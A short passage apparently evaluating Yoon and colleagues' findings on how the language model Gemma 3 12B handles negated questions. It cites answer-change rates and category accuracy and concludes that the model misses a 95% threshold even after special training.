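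Yoon and colleagues' results justify rejecting the claim for Gemma 3 12B. It changed its answer on only 47.4% of negated questions, averaged over six benchmarks, and did worse when the question excluded its preferred answer. The results better support the narrower claim that the model can usually identify the kind of answer required, since when it changed its answer, the new one belonged to the right category 96.8% of the time. Even after the special training, it would miss the 95% threshold, because it still repeated the excluded answer 15% of the time on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.
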